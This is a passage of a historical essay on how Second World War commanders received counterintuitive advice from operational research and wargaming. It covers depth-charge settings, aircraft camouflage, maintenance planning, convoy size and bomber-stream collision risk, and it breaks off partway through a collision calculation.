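# How military planners treated counterintuitive advice from operations research and wargames, and what it implies for AI advice

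## Who advised, who decided and how outcomes are judged

Since about 1940, armed forces have had civilian scientists and analysts advise commanders on how to fight, and they have played wargames for much longer. Some of the resulting advice was counterintuitive, meaning that it contradicted what experienced officers expected or what doctrine then prescribed. It came from operational research, systems analysis and wargaming. These three practices rely on different kinds of evidence, so what an officer could check depended on which one had produced the advice.

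Operational research (OR), called operations research in the United States, is the use of scientific study to improve military operations. According to *The Origins of OR*, a guide from INFORMS, the field's American professional society, the British phrase at first covered only research on fitting radar into Royal Air Force (RAF) tactics. By 1941 it covered any research that helped officers develop tactics and plan operations, much of which was simply gathering data and doing basic statistics. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), dates the first OR group to September 1939, at Fighter Command. Two years later Coastal Command and Bomber Command each had an operational research section (ORS), a group of scientists at headquarters who advised the commander. The US Navy followed in 1942. The Americans recruited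 more widely than the British, taking on businessmen and trial lawyers, on the theory that a lawyer used to working with experts could master a new problem fast.

Systems analysis compares whole weapon systems or strategies, often for a future war, by modelling their costs and effects. It developed early on at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force from the late 1940s. Mathematicians, engineers and economists there finished a huge study of strategic bombing systems in 1950. In *The Air Force and Operations Research*, Perry (1969) wrote that wartime operations research had helped the services do better what they would have had to do anyway, while the postwar questions were which weapons to buy and which strategy to buy them for. Analysts had no combat records from a nuclear war to work from. Perry quoted a warning from Solly Zuckerman, a British scientist who had advised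 air commanders, that the less an analysis rests on experience, the less precise its conclusions are, however glamorous the mathematics.

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions and either rules or an umpire determines the results. It is the oldest of the three. Prussian officers took it up in the 1820s, and the US Naval War College has run games since the 1880s. A game produces almost no statistics, and its evidence consists of what the players tried and what the umpire allowed.

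### How advice reached the commander

The founding document on how analysts' advice reaches commanders is "Scientists at the Operational Level", a 1941 memorandum by the physicist Patrick Blackett. He had built a research group at the army's Anti-Aircraft Command in 1940 and moved to Coastal Command in March 1941. According to INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, he wrote the memorandum that autumn, while the RAF was turning scattered groups of scientists into a formal system of sections.

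Blackett argued for putting scientists inside a headquarters partly because the data they needed (signals, track charts, combat reports, weather) were kept in the operations room and, for security reasons, could not generally be sent to the technical establishments that designed weapons. The scientists would collect the record of an operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, and analyse it as quantitatively as they could. They would then "explain" the results, which for Blackett meant relating them numerically to the other facts of the operation and the known performance of the weapons, before considering a change of tactics. He thought collecting the data was enormously valuable by itself, because operational staffs quite often did not know what their own operations were achieving.

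One of Blackett's examples shows how sound advice can look foolish. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but operations then produce two successes for A and four for B. Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of any particular number of hits in a period when the average number is known. To apply this to the example, suppose A is 50 per cent better and crews use the two weapons equally often. Each success then has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to A, and A will have two or fewer of six successes about 18 per cent of the time. That is too often for the result to overturn the department's calculation. But an officer who has watched B succeed twice as often as A will find a physicist's advice to keep using A perverse.

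Blackett wrote that a scientist who studied an operational problem very often concluded that the common-sense view was right, and then contributed a numerical proof that gave people more confidence in it. The well-known cases in which analysis overturned common sense are a selection from a larger body of work, much of which confirmed that officers were already doing the right thing.

The head of a section normally held a grade equivalent to wing commander, which made him junior to the heads of the air staff branches whose methods he might criticise. To compensate, he had the title of Scientific Adviser to the commander-in-chief, answered only to him and could see him whenever he needed to. Harold Larnder, who had headed the first section, described in June 1943 how reports reached the commander. A draft went first to the branch it concerned, then to the commander with that branch's comments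 attached, so that he could read the criticism and the reply together. The wording could be blunt inside the command. Larnder compared the section's one great privilege to that of the court jester, who could say what would be treason from anyone else.

This kind of access had to be maintained. At a meeting without a representative from the research section, Coastal Command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry judged the decision almost certainly a mistake. When Fighter Command's section temporarily moved away from headquarters in 1943, its work soon fell below standard.

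The decision stayed with the officer. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), the textbook that grew out of the US Navy's wartime group, defines operations research as giving an executive "a quantitative basis for decisions", to which the executive adds considerations that are hard to measure, such as politics, morale and tradition. The book also gives a rough rule for how much those considerations should count. Analysts comparing quite different tactics should treat a difference smaller than a factor of about three as a tie. Unmeasured considerations may well outweigh a factor of two, but they should not outweigh a factor of ten.

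Commanders mostly said they were pleased with the arrangement. Arthur Harris of Bomber Command called modern war without an operations research section unthinkable. Donald Bennett, another RAF commander, complained that scientists had "preconceived ideas" and set out to prove them whether they were right or wrong. His worry is fair, because a commander who cannot redo the analysis has no easy way to tell a finding from a pet theory, and direct access to the commander helps the scientist promote either.

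### Guns that seldom hit anything

Early in the Second World War, aircraft were damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious remedy was to put anti-aircraft guns and gunners aboard, and some ships got them, but the programme was expensive and the guns were also needed elsewhere. The gunners had little training and, according to Morse and Kimball, shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks. By that measure the guns seemed a waste, defensible mainly because crews felt safer with them. The argument over the guns lasted nearly a year.

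Analysts then went through the accumulated reports and compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no guns or did not use them. Because the guns were there to protect the ship, the proper measure was how often each group came to harm. The results settled the matter in favour of the guns. Anti-aircraft fire spoiled the pilots' aim. Bombers hit firing ships less often in both low-level and dive-bombing attacks, and the guns more than halved a ship's chance of being sunk.

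The two verdicts on the guns differed because the measure of effectiveness, the quantity by which people judge an operation, had changed. The guns failed when judged by aircraft shot down, but were worth more than they cost when judged by ships saved. An officer who thought guns were for destroying targets would find the second verdict odd until he saw the right comparison, and then he would probably find it obvious.

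The comparison grouped silent ships with unarmed ones, which may attribute to the guns some of the benefit of having been warned. A ship surprised by an aircraft is less likely to open fire and presumably easier to hit. A better test would have compared all armed ships, whether or not they fired, with unarmed ones. The effect was large enough that the conclusion probably stands, but the figure of "more than two" may be inflated.

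The choice of measure can also change design priorities. The Admiralty's operational researchers studied what had put British cruisers out of action. By number of ships hit, bombs were the chief danger, causing more than half of all casualties. The researchers instead measured months out of service, counting a sunk cruiser as 36 months lost, roughly the time needed to build another. By that measure, a torpedo casualty was about three times as serious as a bomb casualty, and most of the loss from bombing came from near misses that exploded under water. They concluded that new cruisers needed better protection below the waterline, even if that meant less armour above it.

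Economists at RAND later called this the criterion problem. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, argues that no general method exists for choosing the right measure, that every choice is partly subjective, and that judgments about historical outcomes are therefore always open to revision. The first two claims are hard to dispute, but it is easy to take the third too far. When people agree on a purpose, some measures are plainly worse than others, and lasting disputes tend to be about the purpose itself. Hardly anyone would have gone back to counting aircraft once someone had pointed out what the guns were for.

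### Four fates and three questions

Advice could be treated in any of four ways. Commanders adopted some of it promptly. In the smallest case on record, an analyst on his first day with a field command saw soldiers queueing to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so he suggested three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. On most days the queue disappeared. Morse and Kimball remark that soldiers in the line may well have had the same idea, but it had never reached anyone with the authority to change the tubs. The decision was easy because the change cost nothing and commanders could see at the next meal whether it worked.

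Other advice came into use only after losses had mounted, a commander had left or better data had come in. Commanders refused some advice altogether. An officer could understand the advice and accept every number, yet still decide that the effect on morale, which the numbers did not include, mattered more.

Withheld advice, the remaining fate, is the hardest to see. Analysts reached a recommendation but never pressed it on the person who could act on it. Perry thought something close to this, a reluctance even to begin the analysis, was common at US Air Force headquarters after the war. The analysts there were nominally supposed to make their chiefs consider options the chiefs would instinctively reject. But "prudent men do not take such positions", Perry wrote, so the analysts kept to narrow questions with numerical answers. Perry worked for RAND, which had grown by taking on the questions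 those analysts avoided, and he was partly inferring their motives from results. Still, the incentive he described affects any adviser whose career depends on the person advised. The 600-pound bomb is a different case, because nobody withheld advice and the section was not present when the decision was made.

Knowing the fate of a piece of advice does not tell anyone whether it was good. That takes three separate questions:

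1. Was the advice sound on the evidence then available?
2. Did the decision-maker follow it?
3. Did events bear it out?

Hindsight tends to confuse the first and third questions. In Blackett's example of two weapons, the advice to keep A can be correct even if A then has a bad month. The gun case does well on the first two questions, with the reservation about surprise on the first. There is less evidence on the third than one might expect. Morse and Kimball's account ends with the decision, so the evidence that the guns worked is the same evidence that produced the advice. Even a later fall in losses would have been ambiguous, because enemies change their tactics and other defences improve in the meantime.

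### Gaps in the record

Refused advice is even harder to judge, because nobody observed what would have happened if planners had followed it. A historian can estimate this, but usually with the adviser's own model, which is what is in dispute.

The advisers also wrote much of the history. The Air Ministry's main source was a set of accounts that the research sections wrote about themselves after the war. INFORMS's reading list on the period relies heavily on the recollections of people who did the work, and the only published history it lists for Fighter Command is the official one. Some accounts appeared very late. Waddington wrote a report on the research against U-boats in 1946 but published it in 1973, in *O.R. in World War 2*. The history of wargaming has the same problem, most notably in the disputed memoirs of Gilbert Roberts, who ran the Royal Navy's anti-submarine games at Liverpool.

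Accounts differ on who prompted the analysis behind larger convoys, the work for which Blackett is best known. Morse and Kimball wrote that the authority that controlled convoys requested it. A book review from the Naval Submarine League quotes Blackett, on the same subject, as saying that research groups found the really vital problems for themselves. Both may be true, since British and American groups each studied the question. Still, each account fits its source's view of the analyst's role, as Morse and Kimball wanted analysts to serve an executive and Blackett prized independence.

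The wartime papers are also incomplete. Larnder noted that sections gave much of their advice by word of mouth or in notes on files, and never wrote it up. He also told his colleagues that when a study found both the best way to use some equipment and that the command had been using it poorly, they should rewrite the version for outside readers so that nobody could work out the second finding. The most widely circulated reports are therefore the least likely to reveal a command's embarrassing mistakes.

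Scientists had every reason to write about their good ideas that commanders turned down, but hardly anyone wrote about the bad ideas that sensible officers stopped. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be observed. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, by the statistician Abraham Wald, dealt with the same problem for bombers, where the aircraft that mattered most were the ones that had not come back to be examined. Because most of the refused proposals missing from the record are bad ones, the remaining cases will make officers look more obstinate, and their advisers more reliable, than they were.

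Watts had a similar problem because he too hand-picked his cases. He argued that he needed only to show that some decisions call for very different criteria, which a few well-chosen examples can do. Examples can likewise show that commanders sometimes rejected good advice because it sounded wrong, but not how often they did so or what share of the strange-sounding advice they heard was worth taking.

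## Statistics from the war against U-boats

The best-known cases of scientists correcting officers come from the campaign against U-boats, the German submarines that tried to cut off Britain's food, oil and munitions. The campaign also left enough figures to test some of the corrections. By the Air Ministry's count, the Allies lost about 2.2 million tons of shipping in 1941, or 62,000 tons for every U-boat they sank. Aircraft sank very few of those U-boats. Coastal Command, which flew the patrols, could not easily learn why from its crews, because they attacked too rarely to improve with practice or discover that the standard method was wrong. According to the historian Colin Baxter, a crew typically flew about 500 hours for each attack. One senior officer estimated that a crew would make a single attack in a whole tour of duty.

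### Setting the depth charges

The aircraft's main weapon was the depth charge, an explosive canister with a fuse that water pressure sets off at a chosen depth. Crews dropped several in a row, or "stick", along the line of flight. For the first two years of the war, they commonly set the charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down.

The argument for that depth was sensible. A U-boat on the surface often saw the aircraft first and dived. On average, about 50 seconds passed between the boat's disappearance and the aircraft's arrival overhead, according to the naval analyst Brian McCue's review of *Blackett's War*, Stephen Budiansky's history of the scientists who fought the U-boats. Planners estimated how deep a boat could go in that time and set the charges to explode at that depth. The boat could also turn and travel some unknown distance in that time, so they advised crews to spread the charges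 widely.

Baxter counts only two U-boats sunk in 215 attacks up to May 1941. Assessors classed about 1 per cent of attacks as "definitely sunk" and another 2.5 per cent as "probably sunk", and credited a further 15 per cent with some damage.

E. J. Williams, a physicist in Coastal Command's research section, sorted attacks by how long the U-boat had been out of sight, instead of relying on the average U-boat's position. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the boat was still visible or had been under for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was about ten times as good a target as one that had been under longer, because the aircrew still knew roughly where it was. On those figures, boats at or near the surface would account for nearly nine-tenths of expected sinkings (40 × 10, against 60 × 1).

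The standard setting was too deep for those boats. A 250-pound charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded 100 feet down did little to a boat on the surface. Planners had chosen the setting for the average target, which crews could hardly ever hit. The depth might be right for a boat that had dived 50 seconds earlier, but the charge still had to fall within 20 feet of a hull that nobody could see.

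Williams advised setting depth charges to explode at about 25 feet, dropping them closer together, and concentrating on U-boats still at or near the surface. He predicted that the share of attacks that sank a U-boat would rise from 1 or 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent.

Part of the idea had appeared in a December 1939 paper, which pointed out that many U-boats were near the surface when attacked and that long-submerged ones were poor targets. Coastal Command's own air staff also knew that surfaced boats mattered most, yet the settings had stayed deep. Williams counted how often each kind of target occurred and estimated what each was worth, which turned a point that officers half accepted into an argument for changing the fuse.

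The Admiralty's anti-submarine committee accepted his report in the summer of 1941. Baxter writes that crews changed the depth setting from 100 feet to 50 and then to 25 as new fuses arrived. But according to the Air Ministry's history, no available fuse could fire at less than 100 feet until a 25-foot one appeared in July 1942. Either way, the advice took about a year to come into general use after the committee accepted it. Blackett later wrote that "we had only turned a depth-setting adjuster" from one mark to another, which leaves out the year that Coastal Command spent waiting for a fuse.

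During that year the scientists also pressed for a stronger explosive. The chance of catching a U-boat within a charge's lethal radius grows with the cube of that radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius improves the chance by about 75 per cent. The best filling was Torpex, which was about 50 per cent more powerful than the old one. Philip Joubert, who took over Coastal Command in June 1941, asked for it repeatedly, but he did not control the supply. The Navy wanted the key ingredient for torpedoes and other weapons, and the Air Ministry wanted it for bombs. An armaments official replied to Joubert that the claims for Torpex rested on a few small trials. Blackett suspected the official of playing down Torpex, "possibly unconsciously", to protect the bombers' share. Torpex charges began to reach squadrons in the spring of 1942, shortly before the shallow fuse did.

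### Why the kill rate stayed low

With both improvements in service, Joubert expected about 20 per cent of attacks to sink a U-boat. The actual figure was 6 per cent, and it had risen to only 7 per cent by the end of 1942, though that was several times better than in 1941.

Joubert concluded that the charge was too weak. He had heard that one of his aircraft had attacked a British submarine, HMS Talisman, apparently with great accuracy, and that the submarine had sailed on undisturbed. The Admiralty's director of anti-submarine warfare told him that Talisman had in fact been 47 feet down and that the damage took at least 14 days to repair. Joubert still put his hopes in the 600-pound bomb, which Coastal Command had chosen without involving its scientists.

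The research section thought the crews were missing their targets. Crews estimated their aiming error at about 20 yards, while the scientists estimated it at 60 to 80. An error of 60 yards is nine times the lethal radius of a depth charge, so if the scientists were right, a somewhat bigger explosion would not help much. The air staff accused the scientists of ignoring the value of a "big bang". Joubert believed his crews, and until cameras had recorded enough attacks, he had no independent way to check their estimate. The photographs showed that most charges fell about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower.

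Coastal Command then made bombing practice much more rigorous, and the scientists used the photographs to refine the length and spacing of the stick. From July to October 1943, about 30 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, compared with 2 or 3 per cent in 1941, and the rate later passed 45 per cent. The 600-pound bomb sank one U-boat in 1943. By the end of the war, crews had used it in 28 attacks, compared with 1,170 for the Torpex charge, which is too few to prove much about the bomb itself. John Slessor, who succeeded Joubert in February 1943 and quarrelled with the scientists over bombers for the Bay of Biscay, called the Torpex charge the decisive weapon of his anti-submarine squadrons.

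The scientists made mistakes too. They worked hard on an early low-level bombsight, wrote instructions for it and toured stations to help introduce it. It failed because it worked only at one preset height and was too sensitive to errors in that height. In 1941 they were pessimistic about another sight, which became the only successful visual sight for low-level bombing. Crews still sank more U-boats judging the release by eye than using any sight.

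How much of the improvement came from the shallow setting is uncertain. According to Blackett, captured U-boat crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive when they had only changed the depth setting. Baxter replies that the crews were right, because the British had introduced Torpex. Joubert, who did not think highly of the charge, thought the setting had done at least as much as the filling. The new setting and Torpex arrived within months of each other, and aim then improved, so the rising total does not show how much each contributed. Given the geometry, a 100-foot setting is very unlikely to have worked with any of the available explosives. Williams's diagnosis was right, but his forecast was too optimistic, given that crews were missing by 60 yards.

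### White aircraft

The shallow depth-charge setting worked best when the aircraft arrived before the U-boat had submerged, so it was important that the U-boat's lookouts saw the aircraft late. The research section reviewed all sightings up to May 1941. In nearly 40 per cent of them, the U-boat was already diving when the aircrew first saw it, and in another 20 per cent only the periscope was showing. At least 60 per cent of the boats had therefore seen the aircraft first, and others must have escaped without the aircrew ever seeing them.

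The standard underside was matt black, which suits a night bomber avoiding searchlights. But a lookout at sea usually saw the aircraft against a bright overcast sky. Only light reflected from the water reached the underside, and it was about a twentieth as strong as light from the sky. Even a perfectly white aircraft would therefore look dark, though less dark than one painted any other colour. By the end of 1941 Coastal Command had painted its anti-submarine aircraft white underneath and on the sides.

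In the spring of 1941, No. 15 Group, a flying formation, had asked for permission to paint the undersides of its aircraft light blue. Some airmen had noticed before the scientists did that the official black was an odd choice. The scientists encouraged the experiments and supplied the optical analysis.

### Flying more with fewer aircraft ready

In 1942 Coastal Command was short of long-range aircraft, so it asked the research section how to reduce maintenance so that the aircraft it had could fly more. The answer involved giving up the habit of keeping a high proportion of aircraft serviceable, meaning ready to fly. Commanders like to see a high proportion, but a squadron can have too many aircraft ready.

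Flying creates the mechanics' work, so a squadron can keep more aircraft ready by flying less. In an invented example, each sortie creates work that keeps an aircraft in the hangar for two days, and the mechanics can work on eight aircraft at once. The squadron can then sustain four sorties a day. If it has 20 aircraft, eight will be in the hangar and 12, or 60 per cent, will be ready. If the commander insists on having 75 per cent ready, only five aircraft may be in the hangar at any time, and the simplest way to achieve that is to cut flying to two and a half sorties a day. The squadron then has more aircraft ready, but some of its mechanics are idle and it flies three-eighths less.

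In November 1942 the section reported that a squadron needed the right level of serviceability, not necessarily a high one. Williams had started the work, and a biologist named C. Gordon supervised it. The section also found that maintenance work was proportional to hours flown. The RAF assigned mechanics by the number of aircraft in a squadron, which made little sense if one squadron flew twice as many hours as another. A commander should plan the flying first and then fit the maintenance to it.

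The scientists tested this on No. 502 Squadron, which flew two-engined Whitleys. They planned its flying and sent it on routine anti-submarine patrols whenever the weather allowed. They then added one sortie per day of fit weather until there was always one aircraft waiting for mechanics, a sign that the mechanics as a whole had no spare time. A single observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half-hour. The team also tracked how the men spent their time, in case one trade, such as electricians, was holding up the rest.

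In three of the trial's five months the squadron beat its own previous best flying effort per aircraft by 61 per cent. It beat the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period by 79 per cent. The maintenance organisation had hardly changed, so the Air Ministry credited most of the gain to the planning. The trial covered only one squadron, however, and people often work harder when someone records what they do every half-hour. That seems unlikely to explain the whole 61 per cent gain over three months, though it may explain some of it.

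Planning also changed how the command thought about weather. Weather and breakdowns together prevented about a quarter of the sorties the command wanted, but maintenance limited how much it could fly over a long period. If planners allowed for the right number of days without flying, the squadrons could make up the lost sorties later, so the command did not have to lose a quarter of its effort. However, a later sortie could not replace one lost in the middle of a convoy battle.

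Coastal Command adopted the system throughout, and the scientists helped design the staff arrangements because only they had run it. In 1944 the Air Ministry set up a research section at Flying Training Command, largely to introduce the system there. Similar studies of maintenance at Transport Command pleased the technical officers, but some senior officers worried that an advisory body was starting to take charge.

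### How many ships to a convoy

A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sail together under armed escort. The Admiralty had resisted convoys in 1917 and then seen them cut losses dramatically, so by 1939 it accepted the principle but thought convoys should not be too large. According to McCue, Blackett's finding contradicted naval doctrine, and perhaps also a lingering feeling that it was unwise to risk too many ships together.

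Blackett, who had moved to the Admiralty in January 1942, came across the question of convoy size while studying the value of the ships and aircraft that protected convoys. He found that convoys lost nearly the same number of ships regardless of size. The figures usually quoted are a loss of 2.5 per cent in smaller convoys, which averaged 32 ships, and 1.1 per cent in larger ones, which averaged 54. That comes to about 0.8 ships lost from a small convoy and 0.6 from a large one.

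A US Navy analysis, *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, shows the same pattern in 114 transatlantic convoys followed through the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below is a rough calculation from the midpoint of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average ships sunk per convoy | Average escorts | Approximate loss per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 4.6% |
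| 30–49 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.7% |

A sceptical admiral had good reason to doubt such figures. The American analysts admitted that the losses were too few for unquestionable statistical significance. Convoys also differed in more than size. On northerly routes, slow convoys lost an average of 1.9 ships each and faster ones 1.3. On days when U-boats were in contact, convoys without air cover had an average of 1.75 ships torpedoed, and those with air cover had 0.60. If the larger convoys happened to be faster or better covered, the analysts would have attributed to size an effect of speed or air cover.

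A link between convoy size and losses would be less likely to be a coincidence if analysts could explain it. The American analysts split a ship's danger into three parts: the chance that a U-boat finds the convoy, the chance that it then reaches a firing position, and the number of ships it sinks from there.

A U-boat must first find ships to attack. It has 64 chances to sight 64 ships sailing alone, but only one chance if they sail as a convoy. A convoy makes more smoke and noise than a single ship, so it can be detected from farther away. The analysts assumed that detection range grows with the cube root of the number of ships, which makes it four times as great for 64 ships. Sailing in convoy therefore reduces the number of contacts by a factor of 16.

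The second part depends on the escorts, which guard the perimeter of the area the merchant ships fill. If four convoys each have 15 merchant ships, six escorts and a perimeter of 24 miles, every escort guards four miles. Merging them produces a convoy with 60 merchant ships and four times the area of each original, but only twice the perimeter, or 48 miles. Its 24 escorts each guard two miles, so a U-boat trying to slip between them has about half the chance of getting through.

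Convoy size makes little difference to the third part, because a U-boat inside a convoy already has more targets than it has time and torpedoes to attack. The analysts worked through a salvo fired from 2,000 yards off the side of a convoy, with torpedoes that could run 5,000 yards and so cross about three columns of ships. With ships 140 yards long and 800 yards apart, each torpedo's chance of hitting a ship was 1 − (1 − 140/800)³, or 44 per cent. Adding a tenth column does not change that chance, because the torpedo would run out of range before reaching it.

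If the same number of U-boats attack those 60 ships, they should therefore sink about half as many when the ships sail in the merged convoy, and fewer U-boats should find it. The perimeter argument does not by itself explain the figures in the table, because the larger convoys there had hardly any more escorts than the smaller ones. Their screens were thinner, yet they lost no more ships, so large convoys were safer even without the extra escorts that merging would supply.

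Blackett had the statistics first; according to McCue, another analyst worked out the perimeter argument only later. Before finalizing his recommendation, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. He was checking whether he believed his figures enough to risk something on them.

Other objections concerned running large convoys. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes that larger convoys were generally slower and put more strain on ports. Merchant ships kept radio silence and passed visual signals along the rows, which was already difficult in a small convoy. The Americans took port delays most seriously. In their example, a ship spends ten days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90. That lengthens each cycle by a fifth and reduces the cargo delivered by as much as sinking a sixth of the ships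 at once. Their data gave less support to the common worry that more ships would straggle in larger convoys, since ships mostly fell behind because their engines failed.

The Admiralty took Blackett's advice, and accounts usually date the decision to the spring of 1943. Losses then fell dramatically, as McCue writes, but much else changed that spring. The Allies were again reading German naval signals in time to steer convoys away from U-boats. Aircraft and escorts had new radar that could pick up a surfaced boat at four miles or more, day or night, and in May the Allies sank more than 40 U-boats. Losses would have fallen steeply with convoys of any size, so the case for large convoys rests mainly on figures from before convoy sizes changed.

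### The analysis of 1918

A reserve officer named Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime, worked on the mathematics of defending ships in convoy during the First World War. The Admiralty printed his analysis early in 1918, but nobody acted on it. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, the naval historian David Waters (2023) describes finding it after the Second World War in the Admiralty's vaults, where it had apparently lain since publication.

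Waters asks why Blackett succeeded where Appleyard had not. He answers partly that civilian scientists in the earlier war worked on devices, such as submarine detectors, and so did not threaten sea officers' authority over how to use the fleet. Blackett's position was also very different, because he ran a department that the Admiralty had created to study operations, so someone there was expected to deal with what he wrote.

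Waters also describes bad statistical advice that the Navy took. Ships bound for Gibraltar sailed with an escort that turned back partway, at about the latitude of St Nazaire. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Navy, ruled that a ship sunk by a U-boat after that point was not a convoy loss, because it had no escort when it sank. The staff counted losses his way for some months. Then a scientific adviser, whom the journal's editor identifies as Frederick Lindemann, had the earlier method restored over the Naval Staff's vigorous opposition. That method counted these sinkings as convoy losses, which made convoys look more dangerous and lone voyages safer than they were. In Waters's view, this kept ships out of convoy and led to thousands of deaths.

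Waters's fury at Lindemann and his lack of figures for the effect are reasons for caution about his estimate of the harm. But the logic about counting is sound. The episode is also a rare surviving example of officers rightly resisting a scientist.

### A salvo attack on large convoys

The third part of the American argument included an exception. With very long-range torpedoes, the number of ships sunk per salvo would keep rising as the convoy grew. The Germans had such a torpedo, the steam-driven G7a, which could run 13,000 yards. Their best captains preferred the electric G7e, which could run only 5,500.

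*The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) examines what might have happened had the U-boats attacked differently. In practice, U-boats gathered in wolf packs but attacked independently. The most admired captains slipped through the escorts and fired at individual ships from close range, and the perimeter argument held for attacks of this kind. The alternative was to stay outside the screen and fire at the convoy as a whole. British officers called this "browning", a shooting term for firing into a mass of birds without picking one out. The Admiralty's anti-submarine staff had described it in September 1940. They estimated that a torpedo fired from the better angles, about 8,000 yards from the centre of a 45-ship convoy, had a 70 to 95 per cent chance of hitting a ship.

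Browning argues that the geometry can instead favor the U-boat. A merged convoy with four times as many ships looks only twice as wide from the side, so ships fill twice as much of the view and a torpedo is about twice as likely to hit one. The escorts don't affect this calculation because the U-boat never tries to pass them.

A computer simulation of convoy SC107, which had 42 merchant ships and sailed in the autumn of 1942, was calibrated to the real battle. It used German torpedo errors from a post-war study and allowed for ships that blocked the path to others and for cargoes, such as timber, that kept a damaged ship afloat. In the real battle, 14 U-boats fired 32 torpedoes and sank 15 ships over four days. The simulation tested browning, which means firing into a convoy without aiming at a particular ship. Two groups of eight U-boats, one on each side of the convoy, fired 64 torpedoes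 in about a minute and sank 29 ships. They sank 1.81 ships per U-boat, compared with 1.07 in the real battle, but about the same number per torpedo. The number per U-boat rose because every boat fired a full salvo, including those with inexperienced captains who might otherwise have fired nothing. For TM1, a convoy of only nine tankers, browning did about as well as the real attack.

The escorts do almost nothing in the simulation. Lloyd and colleagues justify this by citing the performance of SC107's escorts, which lacked working radar and could not see surfaced U-boats at night. That is reasonable for a first surprise attack in 1942, but it would have become less so once the Allies had met the tactic a few times and fitted better radar. The simulation also assumes that 16 U-boats could take up position on both sides of a convoy and fire together. This would have required a commander on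 the spot, but Admiral Karl Dönitz directed the boats by radio from shore.

By the American rule for contacts, merging four convoys into one cuts how often U-boats find the ships to about 40 per cent of the original figure. Against captains who had to slip through the screen, the stronger screen halves losses again, to about 20 per cent of the original. Against browning, the doubled chance of a hit raises losses to about 80 per cent. This is rough arithmetic with two simplified models, but it suggests that browning would have wiped out most of the advantage of large convoys.

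The Germans never adopted it. Lloyd and colleagues blame the lack of German operational research, Dönitz's way of commanding and a Nazi cult of the individual ace. Meanwhile, the Royal Navy was using wargames to teach escort captains how to catch those aces. Blackett's advice was right for the enemy Britain faced, but it would have been much less valuable if the Germans had read the Admiralty's 1940 paper.

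### What commanders could check

Planned flying was the easiest of the recommendations to test. A commander could try it on one squadron, count the hours flown and return to the old system if the hours fell. He did not need to understand the theory, and the result did not depend on what the enemy did.

Joubert could check part of the depth-charge advice with simple arithmetic. A charge that kills within 20 feet and explodes 100 feet down will not sink a boat on the surface. He could also see fairly soon that the kill rate was disappointing. If 20 per cent of attacks were lethal, 50 attacks should produce about ten sinkings, and three would be a clear sign that something was wrong. But he could not tell from the count what was wrong, because a weak charge and poor aim both leave the U-boat afloat. Until the photographs came in, he had to choose between his crews' account of their aim and the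 scientists' estimate. He had waited a year for the advice to take effect, and the first results seemed to show that it had been oversold.

The Admiralty could not run such a trial for convoy size. It could check the perimeter argument on paper and ask for the loss tables, but sailing a few large convoys would have taught it little, because the average convoy lost about one ship and many lost none. The American figures covered 114 convoys and took nine months to collect, and their compilers still called the evidence statistically weak. Past convoys, however many there were, also could not show how Dönitz would respond once large convoys became common.

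## Statistics on bomber losses over Germany

In 1941 each British night bomber made its own way to Germany. German controllers at a chain of ground radar stations from Denmark to Germany's western frontier guided night fighters onto single bombers. According to the Air Ministry, Bomber Command's research section compared similar raids in similar weather and found strong signs that losses fell when the bombers arrived close together. The scientists advised sending at least 50 an hour over the target on dark nights and 80 when the moon was high. Headquarters gave the order with some trepidation, and by the end of the war bombers were arriving ten times as densely.

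Flying in a "stream" protected bombers for much the same reason that sailing in convoy protected ships, but many crews tried to avoid it. Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, joined the section in July 1943 at the age of 19. Dyson (2006) recalled in *A Failure of Intelligence* that crews feared collisions more than fighters. Whenever they flew in the stream, they saw other bombers nearly hit them, but they almost never saw a fighter. What they saw was a poor guide to the danger, because crews who met a fighter at close range often did not return.

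### Seven collisions

Arthur Harris had asked about collisions in May 1942, when he was planning to send 1,000 bombers to Cologne. The command had no record of a collision on operations, which allowed the scientists to set an upper limit on the collision rate at the densities of earlier raids. Doubling the number of bombers in the same space doubles both the number that could hit another and the number each could hit, so collisions increase with the square of the concentration. Scaling up the limit on this basis gave no more than one collision an hour over Cologne. A later study found that the raid had lost one aircraft to a collision.

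By 1943 the streams were denser. Reuben Smeed, who ran the team studying losses, believed that fighters were a much greater danger than collisions, but he had no evidence, so he gave Dyson the problem. Dyson used a formula from physics in which a bomber's collision rate is the density of bombers around it, multiplied by their average relative speed and by the area within which two of them would touch. From crew reports he estimated that weaving bombers moved up and down at about 40 miles an hour. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, and his figure for density by a factor of ten. The formula was therefore almost useless for prediction, but even with every factor at its maximum it gave a loss of 1 per cent per operation, well below the usual total of about 5 per cent.

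Dyson then looked for actual collisions. Crews often reported an explosion and two burning objects falling, but a single bomber breaking in half looks the same, so he relied on cases in which damaged aircraft had come home. He excluded a collision over Munich between two Mosquitoes, which were small, fast bombers, because a pilot admitted under gentle questioning that the two had been playing at dogfights. That left seven non-lethal collisions between heavy bombers over Germany.

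In training flights over England, where he knew both totals, lethal collisions outnumbered non-lethal ones by three to one. Applying that ratio to Germany gave:

- 7 × 3 = 21 lethal collisions
- 21 × 2 = 42 aircraft lost
- 42 ÷ 60,000 sorties = 0.07 per cent

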